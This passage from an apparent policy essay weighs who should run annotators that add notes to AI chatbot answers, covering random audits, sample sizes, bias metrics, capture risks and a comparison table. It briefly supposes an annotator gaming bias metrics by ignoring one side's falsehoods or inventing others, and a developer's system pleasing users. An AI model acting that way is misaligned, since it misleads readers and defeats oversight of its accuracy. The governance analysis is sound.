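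Random audits find missing labels, which nothing else on the list would. Singh and colleagues examined 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own service had labelled, mostly for sexual content, and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They then examined 1,000 random posts and found that the service had caught only 22.2% of those they judged harmful. Somebody who checked only the labelled posts would have thought the service was working well. The figures don't carry over to annotators of AI answers, because the researchers did the judging themselves and these labels concern harm instead of truth. But the same method can be used wherever somebody can draw the sample, which Singh and colleagues could do because Bluesky publishes both its posts and its labels.

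Audits of chatbots would need to be larger. If 2% of answers are misleading, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 misleading answers, which is too few to measure well the share that gets caught. Estimating that share to within ten percentage points could take about 4,800 answers. Estimating it separately for errors that favour the left and errors that favour the right could take twice as many.

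To show whether its errors favour one political side, an annotator should publish the share of each side's falsehoods it catches and the share of each side's sound statements it wrongly flags. If critics instead judge it by the number of flags each side receives, it may even out the numbers by ignoring one side's falsehoods or inventing some for the other. Many errors, including Statement A, favour neither side and should be counted separately.

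Staggered terms can stop one government from appointing a majority of a body's members. If nine members serve nine years each and one leaves every year, a government in office for four years can appoint only four. This protection depends on the law preventing that government from dismissing the other five.

Adding safeguards piecemeal can backfire. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that proposals for spreading control over AI tend to move the risk of capture elsewhere instead of removing it, and that half of a reform can be worse than none because powerful actors adapt to it. For example, a duty to correct might penalize an annotator for wrong notes but not for missing ones. The annotator's safest policy would then be to write very few, and an owner who wants fewer notes would get them without giving an order. Random audits of unflagged answers would reveal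 missing notes. Lovén's warning seems less relevant to open data, which rarely makes matters worse on its own, although it does help manipulators study the scoring.

### The case for having no annotator

Some people would reject every candidate and argue that it is safer not to build an annotator at all. An annotator covering the answers of a billion users would have more influence over belief than any newspaper. Every arrangement leaves some part open to capture, and in experiments readers followed wrong verdicts about as readily as correct ones. A captured or mistaken annotator could therefore mislead people on a scale that many separate sources could not.

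The main reply is that developers already shape every answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's written rules as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Anthropic also trains Claude on written principles. People at these companies have influenced how a chatbot handles immigration and wages before any user asks. Without an annotator, readers get only the developer's influence, which is harder to see than a note with a source.

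Power over what people believe would therefore be concentrated even without annotators, but adding one wouldn't necessarily spread that power. A developer that annotates its own chatbot gains a second way to influence the same reader. A single annotator for every chatbot could even reduce the variety of what readers are told. At present, a voter who asks two rival chatbots about a ballot deadline may get different answers and decide to look it up. If one annotator put the same wrong note beside both answers, the voter would lose that reason to check.

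The reply therefore supports using annotators independent of the developer, and more than one for contested claims. A note also leaves the original answer in place, which matters because readers can then compare the two. A single shared note is less dangerous for claims that an official record settles, because anyone can check the note against the record.

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements, and they assume that none of the safeguards is in place.

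| Arrangement | Capture by owner | Capture by state | Capture by faction | Error on contested claims | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High: it judges its own product | Medium: a few companies are easy to threaten | Medium: through lawsuits and lobbying | High: it may please users or protect itself | Weak: mostly to its own managers |
| Host platform | High: it controls rules and display | Medium: for the same reason as developers | Medium: through organised complaints | High: its owner's views may prevail | Weak: it can fix notes but seldom has to |
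| Professional body | Medium: through funding | Medium: through investigations and budgets | Medium: staff may think alike | Medium: experts often grade ambiguous claims differently | Fair: named authors publish corrections |
| Rated crowd | Medium: the owner sets the formula | Low: it is hard to threaten so many people | High: one camp can block notes | Medium: few bad notes but many missed cases | Weak: no rater answers for the result |
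| Public regulator | Medium: through industry lobbying | High: it is part of the state | High: when the governing party controls it | High: officials may favour their own policies | Fair: courts can review it, but slowly |
| Citizen panel | Medium: if a company convenes it | Medium: if a government convenes it | Low: parties can't choose the members | Medium: nobody has tested it on notes | Weak: members leave when they finish |
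| User's choice | Medium: the owner sets the default | Medium: states can press owners and services | High: people tend to choose their own side | High: popular services may repeat popular errors | Weak: a user can only switch |
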